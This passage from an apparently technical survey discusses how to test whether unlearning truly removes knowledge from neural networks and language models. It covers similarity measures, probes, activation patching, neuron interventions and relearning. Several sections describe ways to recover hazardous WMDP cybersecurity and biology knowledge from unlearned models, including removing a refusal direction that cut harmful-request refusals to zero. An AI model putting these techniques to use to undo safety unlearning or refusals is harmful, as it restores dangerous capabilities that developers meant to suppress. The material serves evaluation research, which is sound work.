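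$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X^2)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

The result is 1 if the two models have the same pattern of similarities and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

At each layer, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the original model's hidden states vary most, and then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the main direction before unlearning and the main direction after it. PCA shift measures how far the average hidden state has moved along the original model's two directions. If it moved by $a$ along one and $b$ along the other, the distance at that layer is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The mean PCA distance is the average of these distances over all layers.

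The Fisher information of a weight $w_i$ is the average of $\left(\partial \log p(y \mid x)/\partial w_i\right)^2$ over a set of texts, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct next token. It is large if a slight change to the weight would strongly affect the prediction. If it falls for most weights after unlearning, the model's predictions on those texts have become less sensitive to its weights.

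A small example shows why these measures do not establish whether a fact is readable. Imagine a model whose hidden states have only two numbers, and rotate all of them by a quarter turn:

| Athlete | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis player A | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| Tennis player B | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
| Golfer C | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Golfer D | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) |

Before the rotation, a probe can identify the tennis players by checking whether the first number is above 2. Afterwards, the same probe labels everyone a golfer, but a new probe that checks the second number is right every time, so the sport is as readable as before. Yet PCA similarity has dropped from 1 to 0, and the average hidden state has moved by 4, which is as far as the tennis players were from the golfers. CKA is still 1 because rotation leaves every dot product unchanged. If $R$ is the rotation, then $(XR)(XR)^\top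 = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. A real model whose later layers still relied on the old positions would probably answer wrongly and seem to have forgotten.

Similarity measures can also stay high after unlearning has erased a fact. Suppose four athletes have the hidden states (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), where the second number is 1 for tennis and −1 for golf. If unlearning sets the second number to zero, no probe can recover the sport from these states. But the CKA between the old and new states is 0.99995, their PCA similarity is 1, and their average is unchanged. One fact usually accounts for a tiny part of the variation in a model's hidden states, so a particular fact may be gone even when CKA is close to 1.

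### Four kinds of forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used all of these measures to study when forgetting can be reversed. They classify unlearning by whether it is catastrophic, meaning that the model also loses material it should keep, and by whether it is reversible, meaning that a brief round of further training restores its performance on the forget set. They ran most of the experiments on Yi-6B, a language model with six billion parameters, using arXiv abstracts and computer code as forget sets. They varied the unlearning method, the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) and the number of successive deletion requests.

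A single unlearning request generally caused reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, and retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. CKA and PCA similarity stayed near 1 throughout. The table gives an example of each of the other three kinds of forgetting, with accuracies before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning.

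| Kind of forgetting | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | PCA distance after unlearning | Data for relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, catastrophic | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 | Forget set |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 | Forget set |
| Seemingly irreversible, non-catastrophic | 78.9 → 37.8 → 46.9 | 65.5 → 55.9 → 58.3 | 11.8 | Part of the retain set |

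The models in the first two rows were both trained by gradient ascent with 100 requests, and differ only in the learning rate. Both would have looked close to useless on an output test, but one recovered fully after relearning and the other could not recover. The PCA distance differed between them before any relearning, which is the best evidence that such measures can show differences that output tests miss.

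The last row shows the result a developer would want, but Xu and colleagues rightly call it only "seemingly" irreversible. The model was trained with a method that updates only the most influential weights, and its PCA distance almost matches that of the fully reversible model in the first row. The difference in recovery may depend a lot on the relearning data, which included none of the forget set for this model. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The model in the last row also lost almost ten points on the material it was supposed to keep.

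Xu and colleagues say that PCA distance predicts recovery when the relearning data and budget are fixed. In support of this, across RMU, AltPO and two other methods at a high learning rate, recovery fell from 61.3% to 41.2% as PCA distance rose from 24.7 to 45.7. But between two unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the one with the larger distance recovered more. The gradient ascent version had a distance of 2.56 and recovered from 0% to 77.2%, while the NPO version had a distance of 1.26 and recovered from 20.6% to 43.6%. The scale also varies between models, since Qwen3-14B still scored 75.2% on the forget set at a distance of 25.9. A developer can probably use PCA distance to compare settings of one method on one model, but no single threshold separates suppression from removal.

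In one experiment, gradient ascent reduced forget-set accuracy to zero. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, giving examples in the prompt, paraphrasing and jailbreaking all left it below 0.1%. Relearning on the forget set raised it to 79.2%, but relearning on the same amount of unrelated text, which could not have taught the model the abstracts and programs in the forget set, raised it to 65.7%. Much of the recovery was probably in the general ability to predict text, which gradient ascent had destroyed and which a model never trained on the forget set would also have. The study therefore shows that the damage was reversible, but not how much knowledge of the forget set survived it.

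### Intact features behind a changed classifier

Image classifiers are easier to study because a researcher can choose a whole class for the network to forget, such as birds, and it is practical to train a new network without that class. They also separate features from classification cleanly. The early layers turn a picture into a vector of features, and the last layer has one vector of weights per class and chooses the class whose weights best match the features.

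In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) froze the features of unlearned networks and trained a new linear classifier on them, using labelled pictures from all classes. They also tried a simpler rule that assigns each picture to the class whose average features are closest to its own. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for networks that had to forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

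| Network | Its own output | Linear probe | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Random-label | 0.0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| SVD | 0.0% | 61.8% | 34.5% |
| Retrained from scratch without the class | 0.0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |

Random-label unlearning trains the network on wrong labels for the forgotten class, and SalUn does the same but changes only the most relevant weights. Both left the features almost as informative as before. During random-label unlearning, the network's accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero within a few steps, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

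Gao and colleagues trace this to the last layer. Near the end of normal training, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the class's weight vector points in the same direction as that average. Gradient ascent can then make the network fail on a class just by turning that class's weight vector away. They prove that, if the averages stay fixed, the best solution for a version of gradient ascent is a weight vector pointing exactly opposite the class's average. Measurements on real networks were consistent with this. The forgotten class's weights no longer lined up with its features, while the other classes' weights still lined up with theirs.

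In another test, the unlearning methods could change only the last layer. With random labels, the resulting model scored 0% on the forgotten class and 93.4% on the others, slightly better than the 92.9% from changing the whole network. Its features were identical to the original model's, so this is a clear case of suppression that would count as a success under the usual output scores.

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues set each class's weights to its average features, so an unlearning method can change the weights only by changing the features. They combined this with UNSIR, which uses noise to damage performance on the forgotten class and then repairs performance on the others. The probe's accuracy fell to 31.2%, while the network kept 91.8% accuracy on the other classes. The remedy worked less well with random labels, where the network itself still recognised 80.7% of examples from the forgotten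 class.

### Readable features in retrained networks

The last row of the table changes how to read the others, because a probe could identify the forgotten class in 77.4% of cases even though the retrained network had never seen it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figure for one forgotten class was 85.2%, higher than the 75.0% for the original network. The retrained network had learned features such as edges, textures and shapes from the other classes, and these also help to describe a class it has never seen. The probe learned to identify the class from the labelled pictures. Unlike a tester who holds out an athlete, the researchers could not hold the class out of the probe's training data, because the probe had to predict it.

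Every method in the table failed if the standard is a score of zero. Compared with the retrained network, Random-label and SalUn scored about 15 points higher, while SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD scored lower. Under the nearest-average rule, SCRUB and NegGrad+ scored slightly above the retrained network. Gao and colleagues present scores below the retrained network's as an improvement, but it is not obvious that they are, because a network with less informative features than one that never saw the class has lost something besides the forget set.

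The same difficulty is more severe in *Suppression or Deletion*, a study of 12 unlearning methods. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on smaller datasets. They made it forget birds in CIFAR-10 and petrol pumps in ImageNette, which has ten everyday categories. They then tried to restore the forgotten class by changing the hidden states, an approach related to activation patching.

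To find the part of the hidden state that represents a class, Jang, Lee and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. They kept the 20 features that best indicated a bird, or 40 for a petrol pump. Switching these off in the original model lowered its accuracy on the class by more than 80 points and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than one point. For each feature, they took the value $u$ in the unlearned model and the value $o$ in the original model on the same picture, and replaced $u$ with $u + 10(o-u)$. If the later layers then classified the picture correctly again, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the model's knowledge of the class.

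By this test, most methods only suppressed the class. Jang, Lee and colleagues tried restoration at three layers, and at each one it raised the Random-label model's accuracy on birds from 0% to 100%. Restoration had nearly the same effect on a model that had never seen the labelled birds in CIFAR-10, raising its accuracy from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%. They had retrained that model from the checkpoint before fine-tuning, using only the other nine classes. For petrol pumps, at the earliest of the three layers, restoration reached 43.4% for a retrained model and only 4.3% for Random-label.

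Jang, Lee and colleagues explain that the model had acquired strong features during its first training and that retraining did not remove them. That seems right, since ImageNet-21K contains many pictures of birds, but the intervention itself may also contribute. It exaggerates information from the original model, so that a feature with a value of 1 in the unlearned model and 3 in the original becomes 21. The retrained model had no examples to show what its "bird" output meant. It may have assigned that label by elimination, because the exaggerated features resembled none of the other nine classes.

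Only the EU-K method gave 0% at every layer for both classes, which Jang, Lee and colleagues take as evidence of deletion. EU-K resets some of the layers and retrains them without the forgotten class. This may have removed the information, but the result would also be 0% if the bird features were still there and the retrained layers had never learned to turn them into the answer "bird". Jang, Lee and colleagues also caution that other researchers have extracted features with sparse autoencoders even from models with random weights.

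Whether the features left in the retrained model are a failure depends on the reason for unlearning. If someone asked a company to delete photographs from the fine-tuning data, retraining without them would fully satisfy the request, though the model would still represent birds. If the aim were to stop the model from knowing about birds at all, the features left from its first training would be a failure. Jang, Lee and colleagues want checks on hidden states to be mandatory for privacy-critical uses, but even a model retrained without the deleted data would fail a check that allowed no restoration.

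### Comparing with a range of retrained models

Zero is therefore the wrong standard for readability. A single retrained model is not an ideal standard either, because networks trained from different random starting points end up with different hidden states. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 without the forgotten class. On pictures of that class, the normal range for CKA between two retrained networks was 0.777 to 0.836. Another retrained network, kept aside as a check, averaged 0.800.

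All seven unlearning methods fell outside the range. POUR-D, which is designed to change the features, came closest at 0.630. The original network scored 0.580, so POUR-D had moved slightly towards the retrained networks. SCRUB scored 0.517 and Amnesiac 0.087, which put both further from the retrained networks than the original was, even though they had 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and about 98% or more on the other classes. A large change in the hidden states can therefore move a model away from the never-taught reference, and comparing the model only with the original would not reveal this.

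Yong and colleagues take a score outside the range to mean that a model differs from retrained models by more than chance would explain, but they don't take a score inside it as proof of forgetting. A score outside the range also doesn't show that the model retains knowledge of the forgotten class. They checked this by fine-tuning the networks on five pictures from that class and counting the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on it. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes. POUR-D, which had the closest CKA, needed only 15 or 16 passes in the two of its three runs that reached 90%. Amnesiac, which had one of the most distant, never reached 90%. SCRUB took four or five passes, but its accuracy on all other classes was then 0%, so it had probably started to give every picture the same label. These results are rough, with three runs per method, but they suggest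 that distance from the reference is a poor guide to how much knowledge an adversary could recover.

For language models, the normal range might have to be wider. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then used the same procedure to unlearn one of the datasets. The results diverged whether the procedure was gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. An unlearned model could therefore fall outside a range based on models trained in one order merely because it was trained in another.

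Getting such a range is practical on TOFU, where a tester can train ten reference models that were never taught the material, vary the order of the data, and train the same probe on each. WMDP doesn't have even one such reference model. A probe may show that the answers to WMDP questions are readable in an unlearned model's hidden states, but the tester can't measure how readable they would be in a model that had never learned the material.

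## Tests that change the model's internal computation

A fact can be readable in a hidden state without affecting the model's output. When Gao and colleagues retrained image networks without one class, a new classifier could still pick out that class from the networks' features, but the networks themselves never gave its label. A stricter test is to change a hidden state or a few neurons, let the rest of the computation run, and check whether the model gives the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes and the logit lens as ways to find correlations between internal states and outputs, and activation patching as a way to establish causes.

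The main causal question about an unlearned model is whether the information left inside it is enough to produce the answer. If it is, an adversary with the weights only needs to find a way past whatever blocks the answer, without teaching the model anything.

### Copying a hidden state into another model

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one model, the source, into another, the recipient. The tester runs the source on a prompt and saves its hidden state at one layer and token. The tester then runs the recipient, replaces its hidden state at the same place with the saved one, and lets the later layers run. Any change in the recipient's answer must come from that one vector. The two models have to encode information in roughly the same way, which is a fair assumption when both come from the same original model.

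Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, used patching to find where in a model an answer forms. They fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B model on all of TOFU's fictional authors and a second on all but ten. Given a question about one of the ten and the start of the true answer, the second model predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time, because much of a TOFU answer only repeats the question or follows a template. When Kim and colleagues replaced its hidden state at the last token with the first model's, accuracy rose to 100%. The second model could not have supplied the missing names and dates, so the first model's hidden state must have contained them.

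Copying at the last layer is bound to succeed because only the output step remains, so the informative result is how early copying works. For each token, Kim and colleagues found the earliest layer at which copying succeeded and kept succeeding at every later layer. This layer varied widely between tokens, so a tester who patches only one layer may choose one that is too early for some facts.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

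A team at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea turned patching into a number in May 2026. Their Unlearning Depth Score, introduced in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, measures how far down in the model unlearning has reached. It uses three models:

- the full model, trained on the retain set and the forget set
- the never-taught reference, trained on the retain set alone
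- the unlearned model, which a developer made by applying an unlearning method to the full model

The full model is always the recipient. It learned the facts, so its later layers can turn a hidden state that contains one into the right words.

In each true answer, the tester marks the words that state the fact, such as a name or a genre, and ignores the template around them. The model receives the question and the true answer in one pass and predicts each marked token from the true text before it. Refusals and rambling can't affect the result because the model doesn't generate its own answer. Suppose there are $T$ marked tokens, and the full model gives token $t$ a log-probability of $s_t$.

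In the baseline stage, the tester copies the reference's hidden states at layer $\ell$ into the full model, at the positions where it predicts the marked tokens. The log-probability of token $t$ changes to $s_t^{\mathrm{ref},\ell}$, and the average drop is

$$D_\ell^{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - s_t^{\mathrm{ref},\ell}\right)$$

A large drop means the full model holds information about the fact at this layer that the reference lacks. At early layers the drop can be close to zero, probably because the full model's later layers can still retrieve the fact from the other tokens of the question, which the tester has not changed. The score excludes every layer where the drop is 0.05 or less.

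In the scoring stage, the tester repeats the procedure with the unlearned model as the source, which gives a drop of $D_\ell^{\mathrm{unl}}$. The layer erasure ratio compares the two drops:

$$\mathrm{LER}_\ell = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D_\ell^{\mathrm{unl}}}{D_\ell^{\mathrm{ref}}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Clipping sets negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. If the unlearned model's hidden state damages the prediction as much as the reference's does, the ratio is 1 and the fact is gone from that layer. If the hidden state does no damage, the ratio is 0 and the fact is still there.

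The score for one fact is an average of these ratios, with more weight on the layers that hold more of the fact:

$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell D_\ell^{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot \mathrm{LER}_\ell}{\sum_\ell D_\ell^{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Each weight cancels the denominator of its own ratio, so the score simplifies to a single fraction. The numerator is the damage done by the unlearned model's states, capped at each layer at the damage done by the reference's states and then summed over layers. The denominator is the reference's total damage. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is erased to the reference's level. A model's score is the average over its facts.

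The Sungkyunkwan team checked the scale on models whose training had left out only part of the forget set. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the score was 0.153 when a tenth of the forget set was left out and 0.496 when half was left out. With eight billion parameters, the scores were 0.101 and 0.455. The model trained on none of the forget set scored exactly 1.000, but it is the reference model, so that score was guaranteed.

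### Working through one fact

The paper's clearest example is the answer "historical fiction" in a model treated with IdkDPO, a method that trains a model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. The paper scores this fact with both patching and the logit lens, using the same weighting. The logit lens applies the fixed output step directly to each layer, and its drops are in the log-probability that this step gives the answer. The table lists the drop for the reference, the drop for the unlearned model and the erasure ratio at each layer the paper reports.

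| Layer | Patching: reference | Patching: unlearned | Patching: ratio | Lens: reference | Lens: unlearned | Lens: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ignored | ignored | – | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1.000 |
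| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

For patching, the reference's drops add up to 4.249 and the unlearned model's add up to 0.862, counting its negative drop as zero. The second total divided by the first is 0.20, close to the published score of 0.209, which also includes the layers missing from the table. The same calculation for the lens is 4.549 divided by 5.951, or 0.76, compared with a published 0.801. The model has therefore lost most of the fact according to the lens, but kept most of it according to patching.

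The disagreement is clearest at layer 13. The reference's hidden state lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299, cutting its average probability per token to 27% of its former value, while the unlearned model's state cut it only to 74%. Yet the answer was even less readable through the lens in the unlearned model than in the reference. The team's explanation is that unlearning had shifted the hidden states into a form that the output step can't read directly but that the full model's remaining layers can still process.

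Both measures give the same result at the last layer because only the output step follows it. The unlearned model's own prediction there still assigns the answer about 65% of the full model's probability per token, compared with 18% for the reference. This weakens the example a little, because a tester could have found it without looking inside the model, by supplying the start of the true answer and reading the next-token probabilities. The example is good evidence against the lens, but it doesn't show that patching finds what every output test misses.

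### Limits of the score

The score ranked first among 20 metrics in the team's comparison on 150 unlearned models, but all of these models came from TOFU, where a never-taught reference is easy to make. Without such a reference, a tester can still run the scoring stage alone and average the drops. This average ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994, so a developer could use it to choose between two methods. But a safety case needs to establish how close a model is to complete forgetting, and the developer could not tell that from an average drop of, say, 0.6.

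Because the score is capped at 1, a model that has lost much more than the forget set can get the same perfect score as one that matches the reference. The team therefore advises testers to measure general ability as well. The score also covers only short facts, with the true preceding text supplied, and the team leaves open how to extend it to long explanations or multi-step reasoning.

An average over facts can also hide differences between kinds of fact. One model trained with IdkNLL, which teaches a model to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know", scored 0.076 overall. It scored 0.624 on the 21 yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, titles and every other kind of fact. The team suggests that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, so for names the training changed only the output.

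Using a recipient that already knows the answer can also distort the score. Suppose the unlearned model's state holds no genre, while the reference's state holds a confident wrong guess such as "romance". The full model might use the question to supply the right genre in the first case, but fail to override the wrong guess in the second. The score would then be low even though the unlearned model had kept nothing. Copying the unlearned model's states into a never-taught recipient, as Kim and colleagues did with the full model's states, would rule this out.

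The opposite error is probably more important for safety. RMU is designed to fill hidden states with noise on forget-set text. If a tester copies that noise into the full model, the answer's probability falls and the score rises, whether or not the unlearned model's weights still hold the knowledge. In the team's tests on TOFU, the best version of RMU scored 0.667, slightly above NPO's 0.619. Patching measures what reaches the hidden state on a given prompt, so the tester has to remove the noise to find out whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

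### Undoing the block in models that unlearned hacking knowledge

An informal 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, made an early attempt at this. It describes RMU as flooding the hidden states with "junk" whenever the text is hazardous, which makes the model incoherent. Clearing the junk with a simple change to the hidden states mostly restored the model's coherence.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, extended the approach to many more unlearning methods. They worked in Anthropic's fellows programme and used public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material. They studied individual neurons in the models' feed-forward blocks. Each neuron has a fixed vector, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the hidden state on each token. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested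 appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

The detailed figures come from the press account by 新智元. The interventions are stronger evidence than the finding that 14 of the 23 models still favoured the right answer text, which comes from an output test with no baseline. Some of the questions a model once got right will have been easy to guess from their wording, so a model that was never taught the material would also rank the right answer first on more than a quarter of them.

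Tests that change a model's internal computation point to two ways of hiding an answer. In one, seen in some models, cybersecurity text triggers a disruption of the internal computation. Shone and Dunlap liken this to a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. According to 新智元, the unlearning methods that look most successful on the usual multiple-choice letter test work this way.

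The other way is to block the answer close to the output, as gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR do. The right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the final layers then suppress it. A set of neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active after unlearning, and hundreds of times more active with TAR. TAR had withstood Jang and colleagues' altered prompts on biology questions. A block this strong might well withstand such prompts while leaving the knowledge in place, though that test used different models and a different subject.

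In several of the models, the researchers returned a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. These neurons seem to control whether the model gives the answers more than they store the facts, because so few of them restored answers to several unrelated questions, and facts normally involve more neurons than this. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, the number was between 44 and 273, according to 新智元.

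The other intervention avoids this objection. Unlearning had shifted the models' hidden states in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed only that direction, and the share of questions with the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing the same direction from the hidden states on every prompt can't give a model the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the answers must already have been in the model.

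The companion post also suggests why methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the word "John" in two unrelated answers, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Erasing the hacking fact by changing this neuron would damage the other fact too, and the usual penalty for harming the retain set discourages such changes. Blocking the knowledge near the output, or only when the text is hazardous, avoids much of this damage.

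### Neurons that learn to suppress an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, had already found signs of such blocks with a different technique. They measured each neuron's influence on the answer to be forgotten. If $h$ is the neuron's value and $P$ is the probability of the answer, the influence is

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

A positive result means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one that it works against it. For example, take a neuron with a value of 2. If raising that value by 0.1 would lower the answer's probability by 0.001, the gradient is −0.01 and the influence is −0.02. (Yang and colleagues count every number in the vectors inside the attention and feed-forward parts as a neuron, which is a broader definition than Shone and Dunlap's.)

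Unlearning can make an answer less likely by reducing the influence of neurons that support it or by causing other neurons to suppress it. Yang and colleagues compared the two effects in Llama-3.2-3B after it had unlearned facts about celebrities. Under gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU and other common methods, the suppressing influence generally grew by more than the supporting influence shrank. They call the neurons that begin to suppress the answer "spurious unlearning neurons" and argue that later training can disrupt them, allowing the original knowledge to affect the model's answers again.

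These scores only estimate the effect of an intervention, because a gradient gives the effect of a very small change to a neuron, and switching the neuron off altogether could have a different effect. But Yang and colleagues also tested the idea by changing how the model unlearns. Their method, SSIUU, is gradient difference with a penalty on any growth in negative influence, so unlearning has to lower the answer's probability by weakening the neurons that raise it. They then retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest.

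After plain gradient difference, Llama answered 48.1% of the other questions correctly, up from zero. With the penalty, it answered 14.8%. For Qwen-2.5, the figures were 27.8% and 4.8%. Since the penalty is the main difference between the methods, this is decent but not overwhelming evidence that neurons that suppress the knowledge are part of the reason it comes back. NPO reached only 18.3% on Llama without any such penalty, and when Yang and colleagues retrained Qwen on three tenths of the facts, SSIUU's figure rose to 29.4%. The samples may also be small, as 4.8% and 14.8% look like one question in 21 and four in 27. And because the facts concern real celebrities, there is no comparison model that was never taught them, which would show how many of the recovered answers were guesses.

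### When an intervention recovers nothing

The same intervention can restore much of the unlearned knowledge in one model and little in another. An informal experiment tested public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned WMDP's biology material. The unlearning methods included ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU designed to survive later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP, which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. The experiment removed the direction in which unlearning had shifted each model's hidden states. The original model, before unlearning, scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

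| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% |

Removing random directions had no significant effect, so the gains don't come from just any disturbance to the model. The experiment found no confirmed recovery for gradient difference or a variant of NPO.

These results don't show that IDK-AP removed more knowledge than RMU, because a model can retain knowledge that removing one particular direction doesn't recover. The experimenter suspected that the models might still have the knowledge but be refusing to answer, as they do with harmful requests, and looked for a direction that controls refusal. Only ILU-RMU had a clean one. Removing it cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but left its biology score about the same, with any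 gain above 1.4 points ruled out at 95% confidence. Removing the other direction from the same model raised its score by more than 23 points, so the lack of improvement after removing the refusal direction didn't mean the knowledge was gone.

A failed recovery therefore shows only that this change at this layer was not enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives several reasons why patching can fail even when the tester's account of the model is roughly right. The copied value may not fit its new context. The behaviour may depend on many directions together rather than one. Or the model may have several circuits for the same job, so unlearning could have blocked two routes to a fact, and reopening one might change nothing. IDK-AP, for example, may spread its block over many directions. It may also have done more general damage than RMU, since its model scored about 47% on a test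 of general knowledge, compared with about 62% for the RMU model.

A successful recovery also needs checking. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends control interventions that copy in unrelated states, because an unnatural hidden state can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the fact. Scores can also mislead. In the biology experiment, the NPO model wrote incoherent text on every subject, so its score of 56.4% is little guide to what a person could learn from it. The experimenter read what the RMU and ILU-RMU models wrote on questions where the intervention had changed the answer, and the text supported the right answer in only 40% and 47% of cases, respectively. Much of the remaining text contradicted itself, although the same models often contradicted themselves on questions they had got right all along.

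Removing a direction can recover some of the knowledge a model seems to have forgotten but still miss a lot of it. In the RMU model, it left more than 40% of the lost score unrecovered. Fine-tuning the same model on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology, raised its score to 69.5%, less than four points below the original score.

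## Tests that measure how fast the knowledge comes back

The training on school mathematics could not have taught the RMU model any biology, so most of the answers it recovered must have come from knowledge still in its weights. Researchers call this recovery relearning. In a relearning test, the tester trains an unlearned model further and records how fast and how fully the forgotten material returns. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model this way, so the test also simulates a realistic attack.

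The tester chooses the training data, the number of examples and updates, and the learning rate. The tester then gives exactly the same training to the unlearned model and to a never-taught reference, questions both at regular intervals, and plots each model's scores against the number of updates. If the unlearned model's curve rises sooner or ends higher than the reference's, its weights probably still held some of the knowledge.

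These choices can determine the result. If the learning rate is very low or the run is short, the training may not undo whatever blocks the answers. If the learning rate is very high, it may damage the model so badly that nothing comes back. If the training data contain the forgotten facts, a long run will teach them to both models, so the curves will differ only near the start.

### Relearn time in image networks

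Relearning tests are older than unlearning for language models. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto made image classifiers forget some of their training images in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019). They then retrained the networks on those images and counted the passes needed for the loss to fall to a fixed threshold. They called this count the re-learn time.

Some simple methods looked excellent when judged by error rates. In a test on photographs of ten celebrities, a network trained by gradient ascent to forget one of them got every picture of that person wrong. Its error on the full test set was 18.4%, the same as that of a network retrained without the person. But networks treated with gradient ascent or random labels relearned the forgotten pictures very quickly. Networks treated with Golatkar and colleagues' methods, which add noise to the weights, took longer, closer to the time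 needed by a network that had never seen the pictures.

*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a later score called the Anamnesis Index, which divides the unlearned model's relearn time by the retrained model's. Relearn time here means the number of passes needed to come within a set margin of the original accuracy. The margin is needed because a model may regain most of its accuracy quickly but take very long to regain the last few points. If the unlearned model needs three passes and the retrained model needs 30, the index is 0.1, which suggests that much of the information remains. The aim is a value near 1. A value far above 1 suggests that unlearning changed the weights too much, which could itself draw attention to the deleted data.

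In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out two weaknesses of relearn time. Without a reference point, nobody can say whether a given number of updates is fast or slow. A developer can also lengthen the relearn time by making a model harder to fine-tune, without removing any knowledge.

### What the tester trains on

The simplest relearning test is to train the model on the forget set itself. Any model can learn the facts from this data, so the tester has to rely on differences in how fast models learn them. This test also resembles a less worrying attack, since an adversary who already has the forgotten text gains less by recovering it.

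The tester can instead train the model on part of the forget set and ask only about the facts held out of training, as in the earlier example of the 200 athletes. Of the designs in use, this one can give the clearest proof that knowledge survived.

The tester can also train on related or harmless text, as an ordinary customer might. If the knowledge then returns, the protection is fragile in practice. Whether recovery also proves that the model still had the knowledge before this training depends on the text and the question. An encyclopedia article about viruses could help a model with a virology exam even if it had never been trained on the subject, but the article could not teach it forty consecutive words of a novel. Unrelated text teaches even less, though it can still repair a general ability that unlearning had damaged, as it probably did in Xu and colleagues' experiment with abstracts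 and code.

According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), testers sometimes put related text in the prompt instead of training the model on it. The survey also notes that some models respond to relearning by systematically avoiding the forgotten subject, so a low score afterwards doesn't always mean the knowledge was removed.

### Deeb and Roger's experiments with held-out facts

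Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a method has removed the answer (1948), the unlearned weights should be no different from what they would have been if the answer were 1949, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal then means

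$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They make a model unlearn a whole set of facts, retrain it on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth.

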